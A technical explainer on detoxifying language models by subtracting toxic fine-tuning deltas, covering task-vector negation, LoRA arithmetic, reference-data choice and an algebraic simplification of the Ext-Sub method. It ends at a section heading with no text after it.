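# Separating toxicity from general language skill before subtracting fine-tuned weights

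## What a toxic fine-tune contains besides toxicity

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first pre-train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and the model learns insults and slurs along with everything else. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, more specific set of texts.

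One way to make a model less toxic is to fine-tune a copy of it on toxic text, then subtract the resulting weight changes from the original model. This takes little compute and reduces toxic output, but it can also make the model worse at ordinary language. The usual explanation is that the copy learned more than toxicity from the toxic text, so the subtraction removes more than toxicity. Methods that isolate the toxic part first all depend on this explanation, and the evidence for it is decent but less clear than the papers' introductions suggest.

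Nearly all of that evidence comes from models released between 2019 and 2023, with roughly 100 million to 7 billion weights. The mechanism may well carry over to newer systems, but probably with different numbers.

### Subtracting a fine-tune

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the method its standard form. Let $\theta$ be the pre-trained weights and $\theta_{ft}$ the weights after fine-tuning. The delta, which they call a task vector, is the difference:

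$$\Delta = \theta_{ft} - \theta$$

It has one number per weight, so anyone can add it to, or subtract it from, a model of the same architecture. Adding the whole of it to $\theta$ gives back the fine-tuned copy. Negation goes the other way:

$$\theta' = \theta - \lambda\Delta$$

Here $\lambda$ is the subtraction strength. Subtraction moves the weights along a straight line from the fine-tuned copy through the original model and past it. Training covered only the fine-tuned side of the original model, and there is no guarantee that weights on the other side will give a working model.

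Later work mostly avoids changing every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W$ of size $d \times k$ and trains two thin matrices beside it, $B$ of size $d \times r$ and $A$ of size $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. The layer then computes

$$h = Wx + BAx$$

and the delta for that matrix is the product $BA$. The saving is large. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, the paper behind extraction-before-subtraction (Ext-Sub, which splits each row of the toxic delta against a reference and subtracts one part), used $r = 16$ and trained 0.124% as many parameters as LLaMA-7B contains.

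LoRA makes subtraction slightly treacherous. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, point out, flipping the sign of every trained number achieves nothing, because $(-B)(-A) = BA$. They flip only $B$. A second wrinkle appears when there are two LoRA modules to combine. Zhang and colleagues add modules matrix by matrix, $A$ to $A$ and $B$ to $B$, so subtracting module 2 from module 1 at full strength gives

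$$(B_1 - B_2)(A_1 + A_2) = B_1A_1 - B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 - B_2A_1$$

The last two terms are cross terms that belong to neither fine-tune. Hu and colleagues do their arithmetic on the products $BA$, which produces no cross terms.

Why combine two modules at all? The idea of pairing a good model with a bad one predates weight subtraction. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned an "expert" on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones, and used both to correct a third, untouched model at the moment of choosing each token. If $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the raw scores that the base model, the expert and the anti-expert give to the candidate tokens, the corrected scores are

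$$z + \alpha(z^+ - z^-)$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength. Direct subtraction carries the same pairing into the weights. With $\theta^+$ for the delta from acceptable text (the reference delta) and $\theta^-$ for the one from toxic text (the anti-expert delta), the new delta is

$$\theta' = \theta^+ - \lambda\theta^-$$

which then goes on top of the pre-trained weights. So negation starts from the bare pre-trained model, while direct subtraction starts from a model that has already learned something from acceptable text. That difference turns out to matter a great deal.

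### Measuring toxicity and damage

The weight-subtraction papers score toxicity with Detoxify, an open-source classifier that rates a text between 0 and 1. The toxicity score is the average rating over a batch of generated texts, and the toxicity ratio is the share rated above 0.8. *Ethos* (Gao, Niu and colleagues, 2024) re-expresses the toxic delta in the model's own singular-vector basis and subtracts only the large entries. Its evaluation used 200 texts per OPT model, generated from the prompt "I don't care if this is controversial", so the difference between a ratio of 1.0% and 0.0% is two texts.

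Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not write. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 12.5 means, loosely, that the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were picking among 12.5 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Ilharco's group and Gao's both compute perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Liu and colleagues instead use a larger model to compute the perplexity of their own system's output, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the other two groups'.

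The 4-gram repetition score is the percentage of four-token sequences in an output that repeat an earlier one. In their toxicity experiments, Hu and colleagues disregard any model whose average score reaches 20.

A check like this is necessary because a toxicity classifier is unreliable on broken text. Ilharco and colleagues included a baseline that uses gradient ascent to make GPT-2 Large worse at predicting toxic comments. The classifier labeled none of its output as toxic, but its perplexity on WikiText was above $10^{10}$, which means the model no longer produced language.

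### Why an insult needs grammar

One reason to expect a toxic delta to carry ordinary language skill is that the standard fine-tuning objective rewards the model for predicting every token of the training text, and most tokens in a toxic comment are not toxic. Writing that a senator is a lying crook takes grammar, knowledge of who the senator is, and familiarity with the clipped style of comment threads. The ordinary tokens contribute to the weight update just as the insult does, and the objective does not mark which part of the update is toxic.

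Hu and colleagues make the same point about instruction-following models, where the overlap should be even larger. An anti-expert in that setting is trained on pairs of instructions and bad answers. To produce a bad answer, it must recognise an instruction, stay on topic, tell a coherent story and stop, all of which a good assistant must also do.

Image models provide some geometric evidence that deltas overlap when their tasks share a skill. Ilharco and colleagues compared the directions of deltas from eight image-classification tasks and found that most pairs were nearly perpendicular. The largest overlaps were among two datasets of handwritten or photographed digits and a traffic-sign dataset where reading digits helps. Toxic and polite comments from the same website surely have more in common than digits and traffic signs do.

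The *DExperts* results support the same conclusion for language models. Liu and colleagues tried their method with the toxic anti-expert alone, using the base model in place of the expert. Output perplexity rose from 25.45 for plain GPT-2 to 52.02. With an expert trained on non-toxic comments from the same source, it was only 32.41, and toxicity was also lower. They attribute the worse fluency to a "less effective contrast" between the base model and the anti-expert. In the formula, whatever both fine-tunes learned about the style of online comments appears in both $z^+$ and $z^-$ and cancels. Without the expert, that style stays in the difference, so the system penalises text for sounding like a comment. These results are a good reason to try the same cancellation on weights, but they don't show that it works there, because *DExperts* combines outputs.

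### Does toxic training improve general prediction?

Gao and colleagues' tables seem to provide the most direct evidence. They fine-tuned three sizes of OPT, Meta's 2022 model family, on Civil Comments entries with a toxicity rating above 0.8. At each size, the toxic copy predicted Wikipedia text slightly better than the original did. The OPT rows below are theirs, and the GPT-2 rows come from Ilharco and colleagues, who used the same dataset and cut-off.

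| Model | Original | Toxic fine-tune | After negation | Random step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 23.703 | 23.356 | 25.730 | – |
| OPT-350M | 18.562 | 18.188 | 20.257 | – |
| OPT-1.3B | 12.516 | 12.421 | 16.649 | – |
| GPT-2 Small | 25.2 | 28.1 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 18.5 | 20.2 | 18.9 | 18.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 16.4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.4 |

*Perplexity on WikiText-103; lower is better. The OPT rows use λ = 0.6 for negation. The GPT-2 rows use the largest λ that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original.*

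The OPT gains are about 1% to 2%. If training on abuse makes a model even slightly better at encyclopaedia prose, the delta must contain something besides abuse.

But the GPT-2 models got worse on Wikipedia text after toxic fine-tuning, by 11% for GPT-2 Small and 9% for GPT-2 Medium. Gao and colleagues ran 96 steps of LoRA on part of the attention layers, while Ilharco and colleagues updated the full models over five passes through the data. One guess is that a short, constrained run slightly improves a model's general English, while a long, unconstrained one shifts it toward comment threads and away from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues also report only one run per setting, so their 1% gain is somewhat uncertain even though it appears at three model sizes.

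In the GPT-2 Large experiment, Ilharco and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on *non-toxic* comments, and its WikiText perplexity rose to 17.2, compared with 16.6 for the toxic version. Training on comments can therefore make GPT-2 worse at predicting Wikipedia text even when the comments aren't toxic. This fits the broad diagnosis that a toxic delta contains more than toxicity, since a good part of it would then reflect comments in general. It does not fit the stronger claim that the non-toxic part is general skill, useful for every kind of text. Perplexity on harmless comments would be a better test than perplexity on Wikipedia, because what toxic and non-toxic comments have in common should show up there.

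### What subtraction breaks

Negation at $\lambda = 0.6$ cut OPT-1.3B's toxicity ratio from 15.5% to 1.0%, but it also raised perplexity by a third, from 12.516 to 16.649. Gao and colleagues found that perplexity climbed steeply once $\lambda$ passed 0.5. In the two smaller models, perplexity rose by about 9% and toxicity fell by less.

These figures suggest that the toxic delta changes weights the model already relied on for ordinary language. Toxic fine-tuning lowered OPT-1.3B's perplexity on Wikipedia text by 0.095 points. If perplexity changed at a constant rate along the line, subtracting 0.6 of the delta would raise it by about 0.06. It actually rose by 4.133, about seventy times as much. For the smaller models, the same calculation gives a factor of seven to ten. The model must have lost more than what the toxic comments taught it, because they taught it almost nothing about Wikipedia.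 Moving the weights a little in the direction of fine-tuning does no harm, but moving them the opposite way does a lot.

The damage is easier to see in generated text. Hu and colleagues give an example in which LLaMA-7B is asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life. The anti-expert was trained on untruthful answers rather than toxic ones, so the example is about what subtraction does to language in general. Before subtraction, the instruction-tuned model wrongly chose the tortoise, citing its slow metabolism. After direct subtraction, it produced the following:

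- At $\lambda = 0.2$ the answer is still wrong, and still fluent.
- At $\lambda = 0.6$ it is wrong and goes round in circles. The text says again and again that the tortoise can move "slowly and steadily", and offers this as the reason it is faster.
- At $\lambda = 1.0$ there is no answer left. The output alternates between one-line verdicts for the tortoise and for the hare, and between them it prints the markers that are supposed to separate the user's turn from the assistant's.

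Those stray markers are a sign that the model has lost part of the instruction format, which includes where to end its own turn. The model learned this format by fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, and the anti-expert learned the same format from the bad answers it was trained on. Subtracting the whole anti-expert at full strength therefore removes the format too. In their toxicity experiments, Hu and colleagues found that the best usable settings for direct subtraction were only $\lambda = 0.4$ with one instruction dataset and 0.2 with the other.

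### Or is any large step harmful?

A simpler explanation may be that any sufficiently big change to a trained network's weights makes it worse, whatever the change contains. If so, there is no shared skill to preserve, and the remedy is just to make smaller changes to the weights.

As a control, Ilharco and colleagues drew a vector of random numbers for each layer, scaled it to the same length as that layer's part of the toxic delta, and applied it in the same way. Perplexity did not change for GPT-2 Large or Medium, and changed by 0.1 for GPT-2 Small (last column of the table). Toxicity also hardly changed in the two larger models (in GPT-2 Large, 4.8% of generations were toxic before and after). Step size alone therefore does not cause the damage, at least at these sizes.

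In the same table, negation cut GPT-2 Large's toxic generations from 4.8% to 0.8% while raising perplexity only from 16.4 to 16.9. The rise is small partly because Ilharco and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 1.0 and reported the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original. The table could not have shown a larger rise, so it is weak evidence that negation is nearly harmless. It does show that negation can usefully reduce GPT-2 Large's toxicity within that limit. For GPT-2 Small, toxic generations fell only from 3.7% to 2.5% under the same limit.

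The dull explanation is partly right, because large random steps do eventually hurt. In Ilharco and colleagues' image models, accuracy on the target and control tasks declined together as the random step grew, whereas subtracting a real delta lowered accuracy on the target task first. Network weights can move in an immense number of directions, most of which barely affect the output. A random vector is spread thinly over all of them, while a fine-tuning delta is concentrated where the output is sensitive. A random step that does nothing therefore shows that direction matters, but not that it matters *because* it holds shared skill. The OPT experiments, where negation did its worst damage, also have no random-vector row for comparison.

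Gao and colleagues also tested direct subtraction, a version of their method without the filtering. It subtracts the same whole toxic delta as negation, at the same $\lambda = 0.6$, but first adds a reference delta from non-toxic comments. On OPT-1.3B, both methods gave a toxicity ratio of 1.0%, but perplexity was 12.675 with direct subtraction and 16.649 with negation. For the two smaller models, direct subtraction left perplexity slightly below the original.

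A line of algebra shows why the shared-skill account predicts this. Suppose the toxic delta is a sum $s + t$, with $s$ for whatever any batch of comments would teach and $t$ for the toxic remainder, and suppose the reference delta is $s + n$, with $n$ specific to the clean comments. Then the two edits are:

$$\text{negation:}\quad \theta - 0.6s - 0.6t$$

$$\text{direct subtraction:}\quad \theta + 0.4s + n - 0.6t$$

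Both edits push the toxic part back by the same amount, but only negation pushes back the shared part. The second edit may also be shorter overall because its pieces cancel, which would support the step-size explanation. But the pieces can cancel only if the two deltas have a lot in common, and that overlap is most of the diagnosis.

The same algebra may explain an apparent conflict between the two groups' results. Direct subtraction at $\lambda = 0.6$ barely changed OPT's perplexity but made LLaMA-7B repeat itself. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the shared part shrinks to zero and the model keeps only the abilities it had before fine-tuning. This does not hurt OPT on Wikipedia, which pre-training already covered, but an instruction-tuned LLaMA loses the instruction format, which it did not learn in pre-training. That loss would hardly affect perplexity on Wikipedia. When Gao and colleagues applied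 direct subtraction at $\lambda = 1.0$ to Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned Llama 2, perplexity rose from 5.265 to 5.273.

*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reaches the same diagnosis for LLaMA-2-7B. It reports that subtracting whole toxic deltas fails to cut toxicity effectively without harming reasoning and general knowledge, and attributes this to a component that those deltas share with other fine-tunes. Removing what the toxic delta had in common with seven unrelated ones, from models trained on material such as physics books and Roman novels, let the subtraction reduce toxicity while maintaining accuracy. The paper takes its baseline figures from earlier work, so the comparison is less controlled than the OPT one.

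All of this assumes, for convenience, that the toxic delta is a sum of two parts. Fine-tuning produces a single set of weight changes, and whether a network's weights allow a clean split at all (a property called weight disentanglement) is a separate and harder question.

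## Choosing the toxic data and the reference data

If the toxic delta is $s + t$ and the reference delta is $s + n$, the shared part $s$ depends on the choice of reference, although the notation makes it look like a fixed part of the toxic fine-tune. Anything the toxic data teaches that the reference data doesn't can end up in $t$, the part that the edit subtracts. That includes register, topic and prompt format as well as abuse.

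Mismatches in the other direction do less harm. Ext-Sub and Ethos both add the whole reference delta to the model, so the model keeps anything that only the reference teaches ($n$). A reference that covers too much is therefore safer than one that covers too little, unless it contains insults, which would count as shared and stay in the model.

No reference can protect everything. These methods compare weight changes rather than texts, so two datasets can share a feature and still change the weights differently. A skill that neither fine-tune touched, such as long division, appears in neither delta, so if subtracting $t$ happens to disturb it, a better reference won't necessarily help.

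### One comment, two references

One toxic comment that Zhang and colleagues print calls an official a jackass, then asks about consultants whose fees exceeded what the official's veto had saved. Fine-tuning on thousands of comments like this teaches a model to insult people, but also to address the reader as "you", ask rhetorical questions, assume some knowledge of local politics, and write without being given an instruction.

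Non-toxic comments from the same site should cancel most of that, because polite readers complain about vetoes and consultants too. The remainder should be mostly the insult, plus any topics that angry commenters favour.

If the reference is instead Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with helpful answers, little besides ordinary English would cancel out. The remainder would include the insults, the style of comment threads and much of the politics, so subtracting it could make the model worse at arguing about public spending.

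A compromise is to turn the toxic comments into answers to instructions. Zhang and colleagues had a chatbot write a plausible instruction for each comment. For the veto comment, the instruction is to identify the criticism someone is making of a person who hired consultants. The toxic data then has the same format as Alpaca, though the voice and subject matter still differ.

| What the toxic data teaches | Clean comments, same site | Alpaca, toxic comments as they are | Alpaca, toxic comments as answers |
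|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | shared | shared | shared |
| Instruction format | in neither | reference only | shared |
| Comment-thread voice | shared | counted as toxic | counted as toxic |
| Local politics | mostly shared | mostly counted as toxic | mostly counted as toxic |
| Insults | counted as toxic | counted as toxic | counted as toxic |

*These are expectations from reading the texts, not measurements.*

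### The two recipes

For Ext-Sub, Hu and colleagues trained two references on general instruction data, one on Alpaca-GPT4 and one on WizardLM-70k. They trained the toxic anti-expert on instruction pairs that Zhang and colleagues had made from Civil Comments. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 103 seed examples, which they reviewed by hand, and then had ChatGPT write the rest, guided each time by five randomly chosen seed examples. After they removed ChatGPT's refusals, 26,792 pairs remained. The *Ext-Sub* page on Hugging Face, where Hu and colleagues share their trained LoRA modules, lists only one toxic module for LLaMA-7B, so they apparently used the same toxic delta with both references.

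The training data for the untruthful anti-experts matched the reference data much more closely. ChatGPT, prompted to act as a "Lie generator", answered the same Alpaca or WizardLM instructions that the reference used, but changed the facts slightly. The reference and the anti-expert were therefore trained on the same questions in the same format, and only the answers differed.

Gao and colleagues paired toxic and reference data in two ways for Ethos. For the OPT models, they paired comments with a toxicity rating above 0.8 with an equal number, about 23,000, rated 0.0. For Llama2-7B, the reference data was Alpaca and the toxic data was the same instruction set that Hu and colleagues used.

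| Setting | Ext-Sub, LLaMA-7B | Ethos, OPT-1.3B | Ethos, Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | Alpaca-GPT4 or WizardLM-70k | comments rated 0.0 | Alpaca |
| Toxic data | toxic instruction pairs | comments rated above 0.8 | toxic instruction pairs |
| LoRA rank | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Adapted matrices | query and value (inferred) | query and value | query and value |
| Learning rate | 2e-5 | 5e-4 | 1e-4 |
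| Batch size | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| Reference training | 2 epochs | 96 steps | 812 steps |
| Toxic training | 2 epochs | 96 steps | 1,045 steps |

The query and value matrices are two of the weight matrices in each attention layer. Their use in Ext-Sub is inferred from the parameter count. Rank 16 on two square attention matrices in each of LLaMA-7B's 32 layers comes to 0.124% of the model, the same share that Hu and colleagues report. The batch size of 128 was also calculated, from 4 examples per device, 16 accumulation steps and two GPUs.

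The step counts show that the OPT models were trained on far fewer than 23,000 comments. Ninety-six steps of 64 examples is 6,144, about a quarter of the toxic set. The references for the smaller models were trained on even fewer, with 48 steps for OPT-125M and 72 for OPT-350M.

The Llama2 run made two passes through Alpaca, the reference dataset (812 steps), but five passes through a toxic dataset half its size (1,045 steps). Repeating a narrow dataset that often probably puts more of its style and subject matter into the toxic delta, and Alpaca contains little that would cancel them out.

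### When reference and anti-expert don't match

Hu and colleagues tested one kind of mismatch directly by taking the reference from one instruction dataset and the anti-expert from the other. They were trying to remove untruthfulness, which they measured with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false answers.

| Reference | Anti-expert's instructions | Multiple choice correct (%) | Free answers judged true (%) |
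|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | none (no subtraction) | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | Alpaca-GPT4 | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | WizardLM | 36.1 | 34.9 |
| WizardLM | none (no subtraction) | 31.3 | 25.0 |
| WizardLM | WizardLM | 32.7 | 24.7 |
| WizardLM | Alpaca-GPT4 | 33.9 | 22.8 |

*Ext-Sub at λ = 1.0. ChatGPT judged the free answers.*

With Alpaca-GPT4 as the reference, the mismatched anti-expert did slightly better than the matched one. With WizardLM as the reference, the mismatched anti-expert did better on multiple choice but made free answers less truthful than with no subtraction. So a mismatch of this kind doesn't necessarily make the method fail, but it's hard to conclude much more from gaps of one or two points. The mismatch is also mild, because both datasets contain general instructions with assistant-style answers, and Hu and colleagues put both into the same prompt format.

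The toxic anti-expert is a more serious mismatch, because its answers are web comments. Hu and colleagues measured general ability as an average over exam questions, school mathematics and hard reasoning problems. The Alpaca-GPT4 reference scored 25.1. At $\lambda = 2.0$, Ext-Sub scored 24.8 with the matched untruthful anti-expert and 22.6 with the toxic one. Accuracy on a 200-question sample of school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning fell from 11.5% to 6.5%.

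This is what one would expect if Ext-Sub had counted some general skill as toxicity. But other explanations are possible, because the two anti-experts differ in their defect as well as their data, and the toxic delta may be larger. Training a toxic anti-expert on Alpaca's own instructions paired with abusive answers would help separate these explanations.

An experiment on removing two defects in a row also provides some indirect evidence. Direct subtraction gives the same result in either order, but Ext-Sub doesn't, because the first removal changes the module that serves as the reference for the second. With Alpaca-GPT4, removing untruthfulness first left 7.0% of responses toxic, and removing toxicity first left 5.0%.

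Algebraically, changing the reference must change the extracted part, but the results are too noisy to show which order is better. Hu and colleagues say that order matters significantly, especially for toxicity. However, the test had 200 prompts, so 7.0% against 5.0% is 14 responses against 10. With WizardLM, the toxic share went the other way, 10.5% against 11.5%, though the average toxicity score still slightly favoured removing toxicity first.

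### How large and varied must the reference be?

Gao and colleagues argue that the reference dataset doesn't need to be very large or diverse, because it only has to teach the model the format and context of the task, not cover everything in pre-training. They do show that the dataset is needed, since Ethos without it was about as damaging as negation. To support the claim about size, they cite the roughly 23,000 clean comments and a bias experiment whose whole dataset had 1,508 samples. They didn't vary the size or diversity of a reference dataset while holding everything else fixed.

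The OPT results partly support the size claim, because a few thousand clean comments were evidently enough to prevent most of the damage to perplexity. The bias experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Its reference runs lasted 8 steps with a batch size of 6, so each reference delta came from at most 48 sentences. In GPT2-1.5B, adding that delta before subtraction changed the combined score for bias and language quality by less than one point out of 100 for each of gender, race and religion, so a reference that small may have almost no effect.

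Some further evidence comes from machine unlearning, where researchers train a model to forget certain material and use a "retain set" to protect everything else. The retain set plays a similar role to the reference data, but it is used during training rather than in weight arithmetic. *RA$^2$* (2026) cut a retain set of Wikipedia text from 500 examples to as few as 25, repeating them so that the model saw the same total number. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, did not decline steadily. They were 56.56 with 500 examples, 52.85 with 250 and 56.03 with 25. One biology-related score was lower with every smaller subset than with all 500 examples, but it did not fall steadily as the subsets shrank.

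It is plausible that the reference data need not be large, at least above some minimum size. The claim that it need not be diverse is harder to accept, because it needs enough variety to cover the same topics as the toxic data. Clean comments from the same site have this variety almost automatically, which may be why the OPT experiments didn't reveal a problem. A much harder test would be to pair toxic comments about politics, sport and religion with clean comments about sport alone.

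### What to settle before training

The toxic and reference datasets should use the same prompt template, or neither should use one. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) reports earlier unlearning work in which performance dropped most on questions with the same syntax as the forgotten ones. For example, making a model forget when one person was born can affect its answer about when someone else was born. If sentence form alone can spread damage to answers about unrelated people, a difference in prompt format between the datasets is worth removing.

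**Topics.** *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that unlearning most damaged retained examples whose internal representations were closest to the forgotten material. For detoxification, this suggests that the abilities most at risk are those closest to toxic comments, such as heated but civil argument. Wikipedia text wouldn't represent them well. In *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), replacing closely related retain data with Wikipedia text lowered performance on neighbouring knowledge from 0.584 to 0.564 with one unlearning method and from 0.616 to 0.603 with another. Both drops are small but in the expected direction.

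This advice seems to conflict with the notes to the Ext-Sub code, in which Hu and colleagues say that their method works better when good and bad examples differ more, and that the bad examples don't need to closely resemble the good ones. Both can be right if the examples differ greatly in toxicity but are otherwise similar. Comments from one site rated 0.0 and above 0.8 come close to this. Abusive answers to the instructions in the reference data would be an even closer match.

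**Size.** The amount of training matters as well as the number of examples. Suppose the toxic run learns the shared part twice as strongly as the reference run, making the deltas $2s + t$ and $s + n$. Direct subtraction at $\lambda = 0.6$ then leaves $s - 1.2s = -0.2s$, so the model has less of the shared skill than before either fine-tune. Similar dataset sizes, learning rates and step counts make this less likely but don't guarantee equal strength.

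LoRA starts with $B$ at zero and $A$ at random values. Each row of $BA$ is a combination of the rows of $A$, and at rank 16 there are only 16 of them. Two runs with different random $A$ matrices therefore start with almost no directions in common, and unless training changes $A$ a lot, their deltas can look unrelated even when the data is similar. Ext-Sub compares the deltas row by row, so it could misclassify shared skill as toxicity.

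Zhang and colleagues found only a slight loss from merging modules with different initialisations, but they mostly tested adding modules together on classification tasks, where overlap between rows matters less. Starting the modules from the same $A$ has no downside. Gao and colleagues used a single random seed in their experiments, which would normally give the modules the same starting $A$.

Another option is to start the toxic run from the finished reference module, as Zhang and colleagues did with Alpaca-LoRA, an instruction-tuned LLaMA. They then subtracted only the further change:

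$$\theta' = \theta^+ - \lambda(\theta^{\text{toxic}} - \theta^+)$$

At $\lambda = 0.4$, this cut toxic responses to toxic instructions from 20% to 6%, while GPT-4's helpfulness rating for ordinary instructions fell from 7.87 to 7.63 out of 10. The toxic run didn't have to learn the instruction format again, so the subtracted change should contain less of it. The change still includes the style of comment threads, because training on Alpaca didn't teach it.

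Both runs should also adapt the same weight matrices. If the toxic run changes a matrix that the reference run leaves frozen, there is no reference delta to compare it with, and the whole change to that matrix counts as toxic.

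## Extraction-before-subtraction: splitting each row against a reference

After both fine-tunes, Ext-Sub identifies which part of the toxic delta is shared with the reference, separately for each row of every adapted weight matrix. Each row of a weight matrix produces one number in the layer's output, so the matching row of a delta determines how fine-tuning changed that number. Hu and colleagues assume that a row's direction represents a capability and its length represents the capability's strength. On that assumption, any direction the toxic row shares with the reference row is general skill, and the rest of the toxic row is the defect.

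The formula simplifies to subtracting half of the toxic delta and making the reference delta larger, which hardly looks like extraction. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, this removed more toxicity than direct subtraction could without making the text repetitive, but it reduced reasoning ability more than their main results suggest.

### The algorithm, one row at a time

Let $v^+$ be a row of the reference delta and $v^-$ the same row of the anti-expert delta. A hat means the row is scaled to length 1.

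1. Scale both rows to length 1, which gives $\hat v^+ = v^+/|v^+|$ and $\hat v^- = v^-/|v^-|$.
2. Add them. The sum $v^\circ = \hat v^+ + \hat v^-$ points exactly halfway between the two rows, and Hu and colleagues take it as the direction of general capability.
3. Project the toxic row onto that direction. The projection is the general part of the toxic row: $$g = \frac{v^- \cdot v^\circ}{|v^\circ|^2}\, v^\circ$$
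4. Subtract the general part from the toxic row. The remainder is the "deficiency capability": $$\mathrm{Ext}(v^-) = v^- - g$$
5. Subtract $\lambda$ times the remainder from the reference row: $$v' = v^+ - \lambda\,\mathrm{Ext}(v^-)$$

Stacking the new rows gives the new delta for that matrix, which is then added to the pre-trained weights. The procedure uses only arithmetic on two trained modules and needs no further training.

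The paper's notation could mislead someone implementing this. The printed equation for step 3 is a dot product with a unit vector, which gives a single number rather than a row. The pseudocode and surrounding text show that Hu and colleagues mean the vector projection. They also call the common direction a "hyperplane", but the algorithm projects onto a single line.

### A worked example

Two entries are enough to illustrate the split, though real rows have thousands. In this example, the reference row is $v^+ = (3, 0)$, the toxic row is $v^- = (1.2, 1.6)$, and $\lambda = 1$. The rows have lengths 3 and 2, so the unit rows are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Their sum, $(1.6, 0.8)$, is the general direction.

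Projecting $v^-$ onto this direction happens to give $(1.6, 0.8)$ again, because the toxic row has length 2. The remainder is

$$(1.2, 1.6) - (1.6, 0.8) = (-0.4, 0.8)$$

and subtracting it from the reference row gives $(3.4, -0.8)$.

For comparison, direct subtraction removes the whole toxic row. A more conventional way to protect the reference is to split $v^-$ into components parallel and perpendicular to $v^+$, then subtract only the perpendicular component.

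| Edit at λ = 1 | What it subtracts | New row |
|---|---|---|
| Direct subtraction | (1.2, 1.6) | (1.8, −1.6) |
| Perpendicular component only | (0, 1.6) | (3, −1.6) |
| Ext-Sub | (−0.4, 0.8) | (3.4, −0.8) |

The first coordinate is the direction of the reference fine-tune. Direct subtraction cuts it from 3 to 1.8, the perpendicular edit leaves it unchanged, and Ext-Sub increases it to 3.4. The second coordinate is the direction present only in the toxic row, and Ext-Sub changes it half as much as the other two edits do. Doubling Ext-Sub's strength to $\lambda = 2$ gives $(3.8, -1.6)$, which matches their change in the second coordinate but increases the first even more.

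### What the equations simplify to

None of this is peculiar to the example. Hu and colleagues leave their equations as they are, but a few lines of algebra give a much simpler form. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the two rows, so that $\hat v^+ \cdot \hat v^- = c$. Then

$$v^- \cdot v^\circ = |v^-|(1 + c), \qquad |v^\circ|^2 = 2(1 + c)$$

The factor $1 + c$ cancels in the projection, leaving

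$$g = \tfrac{1}{2}|v^-|\,v^\circ = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(v^- + |v^-|\hat v^+\right)$$

$$\mathrm{Ext}(v^-) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(v^- - |v^-|\hat v^+\right)$$

The formula no longer contains the angle. Rescaling the reference row to the toxic row's length, subtracting it from the toxic row, and halving the result gives the remainder. In the example, that is half of $(1.2, 1.6) - (2, 0)$, which is $(-0.4, 0.8)$ as before.

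Putting this into the last step of the algorithm gives

$$v' = \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\frac{|v^-|}{|v^+|}\right)v^+ - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,v^-$$

So Ext-Sub is equivalent to subtracting directly at half strength and enlarging the reference delta by an amount that varies by row. This holds for any two rows unless one is zero or they point in exactly opposite directions. In those cases, the published formula divides by zero.

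The identity changes how to read comparisons at the same $\lambda$. On the tortoise and hare question, Ext-Sub at $\lambda = 0.2$ repeats the unedited model's wrong answer word for word. At 0.6 the answer says that the tortoise is generally slower, and at 1.0 it says that a hare is generally faster, though the tortoise could catch up in a long race. All three answers are fluent, whereas direct subtraction gives a circular answer at 0.6 and collapses at 1.0. But Ext-Sub at 1.0 subtracts only half of the anti-expert delta, which is less than direct subtraction removes at 0.6.

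It is fairer to compare Ext-Sub at $\lambda = 2$ with direct subtraction at $\lambda = 1$, because each subtracts the whole anti-expert delta once. With the Alpaca-GPT4 reference and the matching untruthful anti-expert, direct subtraction at 1 destroyed the tortoise answer, while Ext-Sub at 2 was the best setting Hu and colleagues found for truthfulness. The two edits differ only in the enlarged reference, so that must be what keeps the model working.

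### Why enlarging the reference protects the model

Suppose that the two rows have equal length. The formula becomes

$$v' = v^+ + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(v^+ - v^-\right)$$

which adds a multiple of the difference between the two deltas, much as *DExperts* adds a multiple of the difference between two models' scores. Now write the reference row as $s + n$ and the toxic row as $s + t$, with $s$ for shared skill, as before. Then

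$$\text{direct subtraction:}\quad (1 - \lambda)s + n - \lambda t$$

$$\text{Ext-Sub:}\quad s + \left(1 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)n - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}t$$

Direct subtraction removes all of the shared skill at $\lambda = 1$, whereas Ext-Sub keeps all of it at every strength. If $s$ contains the instruction format, that would explain why Ext-Sub can subtract the whole anti-expert delta and still give coherent answers.

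The formula rescales the reference, so assuming equal lengths is not very restrictive. If the toxic run trained harder and ended up with $2s + 2t$, the formula scales the reference up by twice as much, and the shared part still comes out as $s$ when $n$ and $t$ have similar lengths and no overlap. Direct subtraction has no such correction. The rescaling doesn't help if the toxic run learned only the shared part more strongly.

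The drawback is $n$, the material that only the reference taught. At $\lambda = 2$ the model receives twice as much of it, an amount never tested during training. For an Alpaca reference, $n$ might include a fairly harmless helpful tone, but also whatever the fine-tuning disturbed in the pre-trained model.

### A split that ignores what the rows contain

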